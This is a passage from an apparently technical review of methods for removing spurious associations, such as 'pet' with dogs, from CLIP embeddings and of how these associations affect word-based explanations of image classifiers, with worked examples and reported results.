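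How much damage it does depends on how close the class is to the removed direction. Suppose that embeddings have two entries, one for a dog's body and one for pet surroundings, and that the vector for "dog" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the direction for "pet" is $(0, 1)$, the projection leaves $(0.8, 0)$, which is just the dog's body. But many captions about pets accompany pictures of dogs, so the direction for "pet" may be closer to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its cosine with "dog" is then 0.96, and the projection leaves

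$$(0.8, 0.6) - 0.96 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, -0.168).$$

This vector has a length of 0.28, so 72% of the original length is gone. In general, a cosine of $c$ leaves a length of $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, so removing a closer association also removes more of the class. The remaining length is 0.87 for a cosine of 0.5 and 0.44 for a cosine of 0.9.

The projection was supposed to make the sofa irrelevant, but it also causes a sofa in the image to lower the score for "dog". The new "dog" vector has a dot product of 0.224 with the image vector for a dog in the snow, $(1, 0)$, but only 0.056 with the one for a dog on a sofa, $(1, 1)$.

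High cosines are common in CLIP. Chuang and colleagues report that the text for "landbird" has a cosine of 0.75 with land backgrounds and 0.66 with water backgrounds, while the text for "waterbird" has 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. Much of this similarity is shared by all texts, since CLIP's text embeddings point in broadly similar directions. Removing a component that both classes share equally does not change which class has the higher dot product with an image, so the differences between these cosines affect classification more than their size does.

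Projection is more likely to distort an explanation that ranks hundreds of different words. If a picture matches "pet", projecting out "pet" lowers each word's score in proportion to the word's similarity to "pet", so "fur" and "paws" could fall down the list along with "cuddly".

### Pairs of prompts

Chuang and colleagues found that projection alone helped little, and they added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that name the same class but different attributes, such as "A photo of a male celebrity with dark hair" and the same sentence with "female". The two should have the same embedding once gender is gone. Let $d_1, \dots, d_n$ be the differences between the two embeddings in each of $n$ such pairs. The calibrated matrix minimises

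$$\lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert P d_k \rVert^2 ,$$

and the solution is

$$P^* = P_0\Big(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse shrinks vectors along the differences between paired prompts. For a single pair with a cosine of 0.9, the squared length of the difference is 0.2, so at $\lambda = 1000$, the value used in the classification experiments, the component along that difference shrinks to $1/201$ of its size before $P_0$ is applied. The difference approximates the unwanted direction better than a prompt about the attribute alone, because the class information the two prompts share largely cancels out.

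The results for a small CLIP model support this. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where the model is least accurate. The attribute is the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, where the task is to classify hair as blond or dark.

| Text embeddings | Waterbirds: worst group, average (%) | CelebA: worst group, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.6, 77.3 | 75.9, 82.3 |
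| Projection alone | 48.1, 83.6 | 61.4, 86.4 |
| Projection and calibration | 74.0, 78.7 | 82.2, 84.4 |
| The same, with no class names in the pairs | 57.5, 81.4 | 52.8, 85.2 |

On CelebA, projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, even though average accuracy rose. Calibration without class names lowered it by 23.1 points. This is likely because "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" also differ in the hair CLIP associates with each, so removing the difference between them removes some of the information used to classify hair colour. When both prompts name the same hair colour, the hair difference cancels.

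The same idea could help with "pet". The difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a pet husky" and "a photo of a stray husky" should contain less information about the dog's body than the embedding of "pet" does. But someone still has to suspect "pet" first, and some words, such as "cuddly" in "a cuddly wolf", have no clear opposite to use in the paired caption.

An association may also occupy more than one direction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that demographic bias in image-text models is spread over several directions, so neutralising a few entries of the embedding misses some of it. They remove the whole subspace from which a linear classifier could predict the demographic attribute, then add back a neutral average to preserve meaning. They report an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness measures. For "pet", this would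 mean removing the directions for collars, sofas and owners together, and each further direction removed can also remove more information about the dog.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) avoids naming the unwanted attribute at all. Its target is a different error, in which vision-language models describe things that aren't in the picture. Let $m$ be the average of the text embeddings and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the directions in which those embeddings vary most. The method replaces each image embedding $v$ with

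$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v - m)\cdot p_i\big)\,p_i .$$

Removing the directions in which captions vary most could reduce associations nobody has thought of. But these directions need not be spurious. One of them might separate animals from vehicles, a distinction an explanation needs.

### Choosing a different template

*SAGE*, the method of Ye and colleagues, changes only the sentence around the class name. For each image, it tries 80 templates, such as "a photo of a {label}". If $v$ is the image embedding and $u_i^j$ the embedding of class $i$ in template $j$, the template's separation score is

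$$\sigma_j = \max_i \cos(v, u_i^j) - \min_i \cos(v, u_i^j).$$

*SAGE* classifies the image with the template that has the highest score. The reasoning is that a template influenced by the background gives the right and wrong classes similar scores, so a wide gap between those scores suggests that the template captures the object.

This method raised average worst-group accuracy across five CLIP-style models from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. Nobody has to name the spurious attribute, which is an advantage over projection.

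The reasoning behind *SAGE* is less convincing than its average results. With two classes, the separation score is the size of the gap between them, regardless of which class is higher. Suppose that, for a waterbird photographed on land, one template gives 0.25 for "landbird" and 0.20 for "waterbird", and another gives 0.22 and 0.23. *SAGE* picks the first and gets the bird wrong. On Waterbirds, a randomly chosen template averaged 40.1%, so nearly half of the improvement over the standard prompt came without using the score. For the smallest model, the random template did better than *SAGE* (45.8% against 41.3%). The score was more useful on CelebA, where random templates averaged 74.9%.

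Ye and colleagues report 27.6% for the worst Waterbirds group with an unmodified ViT-L/14, while Chuang and colleagues report 45.3% with a model of the same name, probably because their class prompts are worded differently. This gap is as large as many of the improvements reported in this field, so gains from different papers aren't directly comparable.

It is unclear how this would help with explanations. One could choose the template that spreads "cuddly", "short muzzle" and "lorry" furthest apart, but that gives no reason to expect the true words to rank highest.

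### Dropping concepts from the image embedding

Another approach splits each image embedding into concepts and rebuilds it without the unwanted ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (a different team from the one that studied subspaces), first find the main directions in which a set of image embeddings varies. They then rotate these directions so that each image depends strongly on a few of them and hardly at all on the rest. An image embedding becomes approximately

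$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{50} \alpha_j C_j ,$$

where the concept vectors $C_j$ are perpendicular to one another and $\alpha_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ in the image. To find the background concepts in Waterbirds, the team compares each $C_j$ with descriptions that combine different birds and backgrounds. If the best matches share a background but name different birds, the concept counts as spurious and its $\alpha_j$ becomes zero.

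For a CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from dropping the background concepts rather than from the compression. On CelebA, removing eyeglasses, the unwanted attribute in this experiment, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding alone reached 74.9%.

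Removing one of a set of perpendicular concepts leaves the strengths of the others unchanged, so using such concepts could solve the problem with projection if their vectors match the right concepts. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues guarantees this match, but it assumes that the strengths of different concepts vary independently from image to image. The strengths of "dog" and "pet" don't, so the method might merge them into one concept, and an analyst could then not remove one without the other.

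The result on Waterbirds suggests that the method tolerates some dependence. The team lists 4,795 photographs for Waterbirds, which matches the size of the training set, and about 95% of the birds in that set appear on their usual background. But a bird and a forest are separate things in the picture, and many different birds share the same kind of forest, whereas a dog's body and its association with the word "cuddly" can't be separated in this way.

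### Switching off parts of the image encoder

One can also intervene earlier, inside CLIP's image encoder. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) matched the outputs of its attention heads with texts and found that some heads specialise in properties such as colours or places. Removing the heads that respond to backgrounds makes the encoder less sensitive to backgrounds. However, a head can have several functions, and removing the head removes all of them.

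Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide the heads further. The matrix $W$ that determines what information a head passes on can be written as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term takes the input's component along the direction $u_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $v_i$. The method needs no images. It describes each $v_i$ with a few phrases whose CLIP embeddings add up to roughly $v_i$. A language model uses these phrases to identify the terms related to backgrounds, and the method sets their $\sigma_i$ to zero.

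| Image encoder (OpenCLIP ViT-L/14) | Waterbirds, overall (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random terms removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Selected terms removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random control shows that the choice of terms matters, but the finer division adds only 2.6 points over removing whole heads.

The method that worked for backgrounds doesn't work for every concept. Gentile and colleagues used it to suppress sexual and violent content, so that an unsafe query would retrieve the matching safe item. The share of queries that retrieved this item in the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Either the method missed the relevant terms or the concept is spread over too many of them.

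The phrases come from CLIP's text encoder, so they can contain the associations one wants to remove. One term's description is "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". The term may respond to snow, coats or bare branches, and switching it off would affect all of these. To check the descriptions, Gentile and colleagues retrieved the images that best matched each term and had a vision-language model rate the fit. The ratings were high, but winter photographs tend to contain several of these things at once.

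### Fine-tuning against a known correlation

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, fine-tune CLIP instead of editing its vectors. They first run an object detector over the images to list the objects that appear with each class. For each object, they compute how much more accurate CLIP is on images with the object than on images without it. A person then decides whether the object is spurious, because reasonable cues can also affect accuracy. For example, CLIP may do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, though yellow is a sensible cue for a taxi.

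For "baby pacifier", the object was a baby. A small CLIP model recognised only 30.8% of the pacifiers in pictures without one.

The fine-tuning adds several losses of the same form to CLIP's own. For an example $i$, let $G$ be the examples in its group and $\hat{G}$ the others in the batch. For each $p$ in $G$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p' \in G} e^{a_i \cdot b_{p'}/\tau} + \sum_{q \in \hat{G}} e^{a_i \cdot b_q/\tau}},$$

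where $a$ and $b$ are embeddings of images or of texts. One pair of losses groups examples by class, and another groups them by class and background together. Training pulls each group together and pushes it away from the rest, so that "waterbird on land" becomes distinct from "landbird on land". Only the last layer of each encoder changes.

Unusually, Yang and colleagues also measure explanations before and after removing the association. Their explanations are heat maps rather than words. They compare the true class's map with a box around the bird. The score is 0.5 if that map fits the box as well as the best-fitting map of any other class, and higher if it fits better. The table shows results for the worst group in Waterbirds. The last two rows use the new losses, with the background information taken from text or from image labels.

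| Version of CLIP | ResNet-50: accuracy (%), map score | ViT-L/14: accuracy (%), map score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.9, 0.479 | 34.0, 0.551 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1, 0.128 | 89.7, 0.697 |
| New losses, text | 77.5, 0.499 | 89.7, 0.711 |
| New losses, images | 77.5, 0.587 | 90.5, 0.709 |

For the ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32.2 points, but the map score fell sharply. The new losses reached almost the same accuracy with far better maps. For pacifiers, a standard fine-tuning method and the new losses both reached 96.2% accuracy in the worst group, but their map scores were 0.454 and 0.645 respectively, so equally accurate models can have quite different explanations.

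The map scores are also an imperfect measure. They come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight image regions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its maps may not match what the model attends to. Errors in the maps could account for part of the collapse. For the ViT, accuracy and map scores rose together.

This approach works for "collar" and "sofa", which a detector can find, but it can't discover "cuddly" because the detector's list contains names of objects. Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because the CLIP models they studied were no less accurate on blond men. Small gains on CelebA may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method removes a strong association.

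### Correcting both encoders

Most of these methods change either the text embeddings or the image embeddings. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that changing only one damages the match between them. They ran association tests on each encoder separately and found different biases. The image encoder significantly linked men with careers and women with family. In the text encoder, the significant biases concerned race and the link between gender and science. The gender-science bias was large there, but in the image encoder it was small, not significant and in the opposite direction.

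For plain projection, changing one side is less of a problem than it sounds. Since $P_0$ is symmetric and $P_0P_0 = P_0$,

$$(P_0 t)\cdot v = t \cdot (P_0 v) = (P_0 t)\cdot(P_0 v).$$

The dot product of a text embedding $t$ and an image embedding $v$ is the same whether one projects the text, the image or both. But if the two encoders store an association in different directions, a direction derived from the text "pet" may miss the part that the image encoder added, for example by placing wolves close to huskies.

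Zhang and colleagues train a small module to estimate the biased part of each text and image embedding, then subtract it. One loss aligns the biased parts of matching texts and images. It compares how similar each part is to a large set of recent embeddings of its own kind, so that the two vectors are not forced to be identical. Another loss uses pairs of texts such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", and trains their corrected embeddings to match images in the same way. CLIP's original contrastive loss helps keep texts and images aligned.

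The finding matters for explanations because methods such as Text-to-Concept compare CLIP's text embeddings with features mapped into its image space. But the association tests compare texts with texts and images with images, so they don't measure how strongly a word matches an image, which determines the word's rank in an explanation.

### Better classification and truer explanations

None of these studies tests whether the corrected embedding makes explanations in words of a separate classifier more faithful. Yang and colleagues come closest with their heat maps, but these explain CLIP itself.

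An embedding that scores well on these benchmarks may also be less suitable for explanations. A CLIP model does well on Waterbirds if it ignores the background, but someone auditing another bird classifier needs an embedding that represents the background accurately, because the classifier may rely on it. If the reference embedding no longer contains "forest", the explanation can't show that the classifier uses forests. The auditor would then see words about beaks and feathers and miss a real shortcut.

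Projection has the same problem with single words. Projecting out the direction of "pet" makes the embedding of "pet" zero, so its dot product with any vector is also zero, whether or not the classifier uses collars and sofas. An auditor who already distrusts the word could get the same result by deleting it from the concept bank, without distorting the embeddings of "fur" or "paws".

Removing the dog from the vector for "pet" would be more useful than removing "pet" from the vector for the dog. In the earlier example with body shape, pet surroundings and coat, the vector for "pet" was $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Two husky classifiers, with weights $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(2.75, 0, 1)$, both gave "pet" a score of 2.2, although only the first used the surroundings. Projecting out the direction for body shape, $(1, 0, 0)$, leaves $(0, 0.6, 0)$. The scores become 0.6 for the first classifier and 0 for the second,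 which correctly separates them.

Removing these associations requires a direction that represents dogs' bodies without the surroundings typical of pets. The embedding of the text "dog" doesn't provide one if it already includes sofas, as in $(0.8, 0.6)$. Images of dogs cut out of photographs and placed on plain backgrounds might work better. It is harder to say what should remain of "cuddly", since soft fur and a round face are part of the dog's body.

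An analyst could test any of these corrections by training husky classifiers with and without a planted collar shortcut, then explaining both sets with the original and the corrected embedding. A good correction would make "pet" appear less often in explanations of the classifiers that ignore collars, but keep it in explanations of those that use them. Projecting out "pet" would remove it from both sets of explanations, so it would eliminate the false alarms but also miss every real case.

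## Correcting the explanation instead of the embedding

An analyst can also leave the embedding unchanged and correct the concept scores, or change how an explanation uses them. One such correction is older than CLIP and deals with mistakes in human concept labels.

### Averaging out a confounder

A photograph can mislead the people who label it. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) gives the example of a Pelagic cormorant, a seabird whose back is rarely green. The annotator marked "green back" as definitely present because of the colours and reflections in one picture. A network trained on many such labels can learn to predict a green back whenever the light is green.

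They describe the problem with a causal graph. The class $y$ determines the true concepts $d$, and these shape the image $x$. A hidden confounder $u$, such as the lighting, affects both the image and the concepts $c$ that annotators record:

$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d, \qquad c = d + h(u), \qquad x = f_2(u, d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x .$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise, and $f_3(y)$ is the class information in the image that no listed concept describes. A network that learns to predict $c$ from $x$ also learns $h(u)$, because both $x$ and $c$ depend on $u$.

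To remove $u$, Bahadori and Heckerman borrow a technique from economics and statistics called instrumental variables. An instrument is a quantity that is related to the variable under study but independent of the confounder. They use the class label as the instrument, on the assumption that $u$ doesn't depend on the class. The average of the recorded concepts within a class is then

$$E[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + E[h(u)] + E[\varepsilon_d].$$

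The last two terms are the same for every class, so subtracting the overall average removes them.

The first stage replaces the concept labels of each photograph with the averages for its class. The second stage trains a network to predict these averages from the image. Another network then predicts the class from the predicted concepts. The explanation ranks the concepts by how far their predicted values exceed their averages over all images.

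Bahadori and Heckerman tested this on the bird dataset CUB, using 312 concepts. With the correction, the true species was among the five highest-scoring species for 49.3% of the images, compared with 39.5% for an uncorrected bottleneck. For the cormorant, the value of "green back" fell from 1 to 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. In another test, they masked the concepts that each model ranked lowest and retrained its final network. The corrected model kept more of its accuracy, so its ranking better separated useful concepts from useless ones.

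The reported correlation between the concepts predicted from images and the class averages also rose, from 0.406 to 0.508. This gain is weaker evidence of improvement, because the corrected network had learned to predict those averages and so should agree with them.

The correction also removes real differences between photographs of the same class. In some photographs of ivory gulls, the annotators couldn't judge the colours, and "green back" had a value of 0.5. The corrected model predicted 0.08 for one of these photographs. The low value is right for ivory gulls, but it comes from knowledge of the species rather than what the photograph shows. CLIP's scores have a similar fault, because they stay high for a fox's tail when the tail is out of sight.

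### When CLIP supplies the concepts

The class label works as an instrument only if the confounder is independent of the class. This is plausible for an odd reflection, but it fails for CLIP's associations. If $c$ is CLIP's score for "pet", then $h(u)$ includes whatever captions have taught CLIP to add for any picture of a dog. That amount is large for huskies and small for lorries, so the class average becomes

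$$E[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + E[h(u) \mid y] + E[\varepsilon_d],$$

and the middle term no longer cancels.

In the earlier bottleneck example, the "pet" score was 0.8 for a dog's body plus 0.6 for pet surroundings. If half of the husky photographs show such surroundings, the class average is $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.1$. The correction lowers the score of a husky on a sofa from 1.4 to 1.1 and raises that of a husky in the snow from 0.8 to 1.1. It removes the sofa's effect on the score, which was the only real evidence of a pet, and keeps the 0.8 from the dog's body.

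The assumption can fail for human labels too. Photographers usually find cormorants near water, so greenish reflections are probably more common in photos of cormorants than in photos of sparrows. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background depends on the class by design.

A textbook instrument must also affect the outcome only through the variable under study. The term $f_3(y)$ breaks this rule because it links the class directly to the image. Bahadori and Heckerman handle this by first letting the concepts account for as much of the class information as possible. This may help prediction, but it also lets a concept get credit for any visible feature that varies with the class. For example, "pet" could get credit for the shape of a dog.

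A better instrument for "pet" would change the surroundings without changing the dog. For example, an analyst could add a collar to a random half of the photographs and measure how much CLIP's score for "pet" rises. But the analyst could also run the classifier on the same photographs, which would be a more direct test.

### Translating only what drives the prediction

Text-to-Concept can explain a "cat" prediction with "cushions" because it also translates features that don't affect the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* proposes TEXTER, which isolates the features behind the prediction before translating them. For the same cat, TEXTER gives "whisker spots".

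TEXTER starts by measuring how much each neuron contributes to the predicted class. If $z$ is the vector of the photograph's features and $F_c$ the function that computes the score of class $c$ from them, the contribution of neuron $j$ is

$$s_j = z_j \cdot \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100} \frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac{m}{100}\,z\big)}{\partial z_j}.$$

This formula, called integrated gradients, averages the neuron's effect on the class score as all the features go from zero to their actual values. If the class score is a weighted sum of the features, as in the last layer of most classifiers, the formula reduces to the neuron's activation times its weight for that class. TEXTER keeps the six neurons with the largest contributions.

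The procedure then synthesises an image that activates these six neurons, using 512 rounds of small adjustments. To keep the image looking natural, it fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and changes only the phase.

The last step describes the synthetic image in words. TEXTER runs the classifier on six crops of the image, converts their features into CLIP's space with Text-to-Concept's alignment map, and chooses the three phrases with the highest average similarity. Of the 130 candidate phrases for each class, a language model writes 100 from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 after seeing the original photograph.

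For vision transformers, the neurons have to come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the classifier's features. The autoencoder raised the share of synthetic images that one transformer assigned to their intended class from 11% to 99%. For one convolutional network, though, it lowered that share from 79% to 48%.

TEXTER can therefore remove a cue that is in the photograph but doesn't affect the prediction. If a husky classifier ignores sofas, the synthetic image shouldn't contain any. But the image will still contain dog-like shapes, and CLIP still translates it into text, so "pet" can still enter the explanation.

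Some of TEXTER's explanations are hard to connect to visible evidence. For a bee eater, two transformers' explanations included "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display". The researchers take this as a sign that transformers use relations between two birds. But they also mention that the image synthesis tends to repeat patterns, and a repeated bird may look like a pair. The words could also come from bird-watchers' captions. Editing one bird out of the photograph would help distinguish these possibilities.

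### Small gains over random phrases

To test whether the phrases matter to the classifier, the study used CLIPSeg, a segmentation model built on CLIP, to mark the region of the photograph that each phrase describes. The insertion test adds the marked regions to a blank image, starting with the strongest matches, and measures how quickly the class score rises. The deletion test removes them from the photograph and measures how quickly the class score falls. The CLIP score in the table compares the phrases with TEXTER's synthetic image. All these results are for a ResNet-18.

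| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the list | 0.469 | 0.278 | 0.2065 |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.476 | 0.274 | 0.2086 |
| TEXTER | 0.508 | 0.246 | 0.2155 |

TEXTER had the best insertion and deletion results for all five classifiers in the study. Its leads are small, but they are larger than Text-to-Concept's advantage over random phrases. For the ResNet-50, Text-to-Concept did slightly worse than random phrases on both tests.

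The choice of photographs may explain part of TEXTER's lead. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, where one picture often shows several objects, and the phrase list combined the candidates for every class that the classifier predicted. When the classifier predicted "person", for instance, Text-to-Concept chose "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". TEXTER might score better mainly because it picks phrases about the right object. A fairer comparison would draw random phrases only from the candidates for the class being explained.

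The CLIP scores are weak evidence because they compare every method's phrases with images that TEXTER made. When the team used the original ImageNet photographs instead, Text-to-Concept scored 0.3135, TEXTER 0.3077 and random phrases 0.3043. The random phrases score almost as high because a language model or a vision-language model wrote all of them for the right class.

Insertion and deletion tests couldn't expose "pet" either, because CLIPSeg would probably mark the whole dog. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with "cat body" and "striped pattern", which cover nearly the same region.

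### Fitting named concepts to the classifier's features

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), Akash and colleagues' method, uses CLIP earlier in the process. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for a class. To locate each concept, LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the photograph and computes CLIP's similarity between the marked photograph and the concept. These similarities form a matrix $S$ with one row per location and one column per concept.

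Let $A$ contain the classifier's own activations at the same locations. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and looks for a matrix $W$ without negative entries that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - S W^\top \rVert^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is then the direction in the classifier's feature space that best matches one named concept. To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and computes, without using CLIP, how much of each direction is needed to reconstruct the photograph's activations.

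The deletion test removes concepts from the rebuilt activations, and the insertion test adds them back. Both start with the most important concepts and measure the effect on the prediction, and higher scores are better on both. For a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion. FACE, which finds directions without naming them, scored 0.952 and 0.939. LAD therefore provides names with a modestly lower deletion score, which rose to 0.953 when it used 50 concepts instead of 25.

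These scores show that the directions matter to the classifier, but, as with EZPC, the scores would be the same even if the concepts had the wrong names.

Akash and colleagues come closer to a test with a comparison that leaves out CLIP's maps. When they fitted the coefficients freely instead of using $S$, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that are meaningful to the classifier. But maps for arbitrary words might have the same effect, as long as they separate the animal from the background. Random strings worked surprisingly well as concepts in Gare and colleagues' bottleneck, so LAD needs a control with words chosen at random or for another class.

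### Does the fit suppress CLIP's biases?

Akash and colleagues also claim that the fit suppresses concepts that don't agree with the classifier's features, and so reduces CLIP's known biases. As evidence, they compare concept scores on 50 images before and after the fit. The scores are fairly even before it and more spread out afterwards. This shows that the classifier's features change the scores, but not that the concepts with lower scores were the spurious ones. They don't plant a bias or check a known association in any of their experiments.

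A small example shows how the fit could go either way. Take three locations in a photograph: a dog, a sofa and a bare wall. CLIP's map for "pet" is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The classifier has a single feature, which responds only to dog bodies, so its activations are $(1, 0, 0)$. If "pet" is the only concept, the best fit gives it a weight of

$$w = \frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 + 0 \times 0}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 0^2} = 0.8 .$$

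When LAD rebuilds the activations from this weight, the map for "pet" becomes $(1.25, 0, 0)$. The fit has changed CLIP's map to match the classifier, but it has dropped the sofa, which was evidence of a pet, and kept the spurious association with the dog's body. Deleting "pet" would remove the whole dog feature, so the concept would also do well on the deletion test.

The result changes if the list also contains "furry body", with the map $(1, 0, 0)$. This concept reproduces the activations perfectly with a weight of 1, and the best weight for "pet" is 0. Akash and colleagues' claim is correct here because the list contains a better name for the feature.

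"Cuddly" is harder to remove. If its map also covers only the dog, that map is identical to the one for "furry body". Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit equally well, so minimizing the reconstruction error does not favor the visible property.

CLIP also influences which concepts enter the fit. LAD ranks the language model's proposals by how close CLIP places them to the average image of the class. This favours words that often appear in captions for such pictures, which may have helped put "playful cubs" on the list for a bear.

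LAD did well on photographs of the retina, with a deletion score of 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. On photographs of skin lesions it scored 0.418, though the other methods scored lower. The named concepts mostly covered the lesion's edge and the skin around it, while dermatologists rely heavily on the inside of the lesion. Akash and colleagues report this as a limitation and advise against reading the explanations as complete clinical reasoning.

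### Leaving CLIP out

A more radical solution is to build the explanation without CLIP. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) turns an existing classifier into a concept bottleneck model using a text encoder trained only on text. A small network learns to map the classifier's features to a vector $\tilde f$ in the text encoder's space, so that the similarities between $\tilde f$ and the embeddings of the class names reproduce the classifier's class probabilities. Training uses images but no labels, and the original classifier stays frozen.

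Any word can then serve as a concept. If $c_j$ is the text embedding of concept $j$ and $u_k$ that of class name $k$, the bottleneck's class score is

$$S_k = \sum_j (\tilde f \cdot c_j)(c_j \cdot u_k).$$

The left factor measures how well the image matches the concept. The right factor is the concept's weight for the class, computed by comparing the two texts.

Converting a ResNet-50 into a bottleneck with about 20,000 common English words as concepts lowered its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 73.9%. Sammani and colleagues argue that the conversion preserves its reasoning, because the small network learns to copy the original classifier's class probabilities.

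The formula gives reason to doubt this. The weight that connects "pet" to "husky" depends only on the text encoder, so it is the same for every classifier, including one that uses only stripes and fur. Classifiers can differ only in $\tilde f$. For a photograph that the classifier confidently labels "husky", training pulls $\tilde f$ towards the text embedding of "husky". The match between the image and "pet" will then tend to resemble the match between the words "husky" and "pet".

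This removes what CLIP learned from web captions and its tendency to be misled by writing in a picture, but introduces the text encoder's associations. For the duck called a drake, the top concepts include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician Drake than with the bird. For the African grey, a parrot, the top concepts include "Tanzania" and "purple".

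Sammani and colleagues say that such errors account for only about 0.01% of the prediction score. But the average word in a 20,000-word vocabulary accounts for 0.005%, so almost any single word would look negligible by this measure. They also say that the problem is less severe with concepts written for ImageNet's classes, and that bottlenecks built on CLIP also have this problem.

The experiment on a bias is too small to settle much. The researchers collected 140 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds from ImageNet and reduced the influence of every concept that didn't refer to a bird. For one transformer, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 58.6%, which is six more photographs classified correctly.

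They also compare the concepts with those that CLIP finds in the same images. The agreement is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they treat as a sign that their concepts are right. This is reassuring for visible objects, but for a word such as "pet", the agreement could equally mean that people associate the word with dogs both in captions and in other text.

### A few hundred human labels

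Human labels can fix the meaning of a concept without any text encoder, but labelling every image is expensive. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, ask people to label only 340 images and then use an image embedding to extend these labels to the rest. Their method, VH-CBM, relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new point from the known values of nearby points and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The influence of a labelled image with embedding $z'$ on a new image with embedding $z$ depends on the distance between them:

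$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\rho$ controls how quickly the influence fades.

The table gives the average F1 score for the concepts. LF-CBM takes its labels from CLIP, and the ordinary bottleneck learns from human labels alone. Derma is a dataset of skin lesions. DINO is a family of image models that learn without captions.

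| Dataset | LF-CBM | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 labelled images | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | Ordinary bottleneck, all images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

A few hundred labels therefore improve the concepts a great deal. The DINO results matter most because they show that accurate concepts don't require an embedding trained on captions. The Gaussian process may not be essential, though, since a linear classifier on the DINO embeddings did at least as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma. VH-CBM gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than the other bottlenecks.

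This approach removes the direct link between the word "pet" and pictures of dogs, since the word's meaning now comes from the people who label the images. However, it still uses the image encoder to measure how alike two pictures are. Suppose a wolf and a husky have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so the squared distance between their unit-length embeddings is 0.1. If $\rho^2$ is also 0.1, a husky labelled "pet" influences the wolf's score at $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of full strength. An unrelated picture with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the wolf influences the score at less than 1% of full strength.

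Labelling a few wolves would correct this, but the method may not prompt people to do so. Debole and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to choose which concepts people label in each new image. If many nearby huskies already have the label "pet", the model may label the wolf a pet with high confidence, and the method may then choose other concepts for people to label.

People would also need a rule for labelling "pet" when a photograph shows no collar or owner. Without that rule, they may mark every husky as a pet, which would bring the association back. VH-CBM also builds a new classifier, so an auditor can't use it to find out which cues an existing classifier uses.

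### Grouping words that CLIP can't separate

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, accept that CLIP mixes related concepts and make the mixture visible. In a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together. Their bottleneck combines such concepts into a few nodes, and the explanation shows each node as a word cloud.

Each node combines the concept scores $u_1, \dots, u_p$ with a formula called a Choquet integral:

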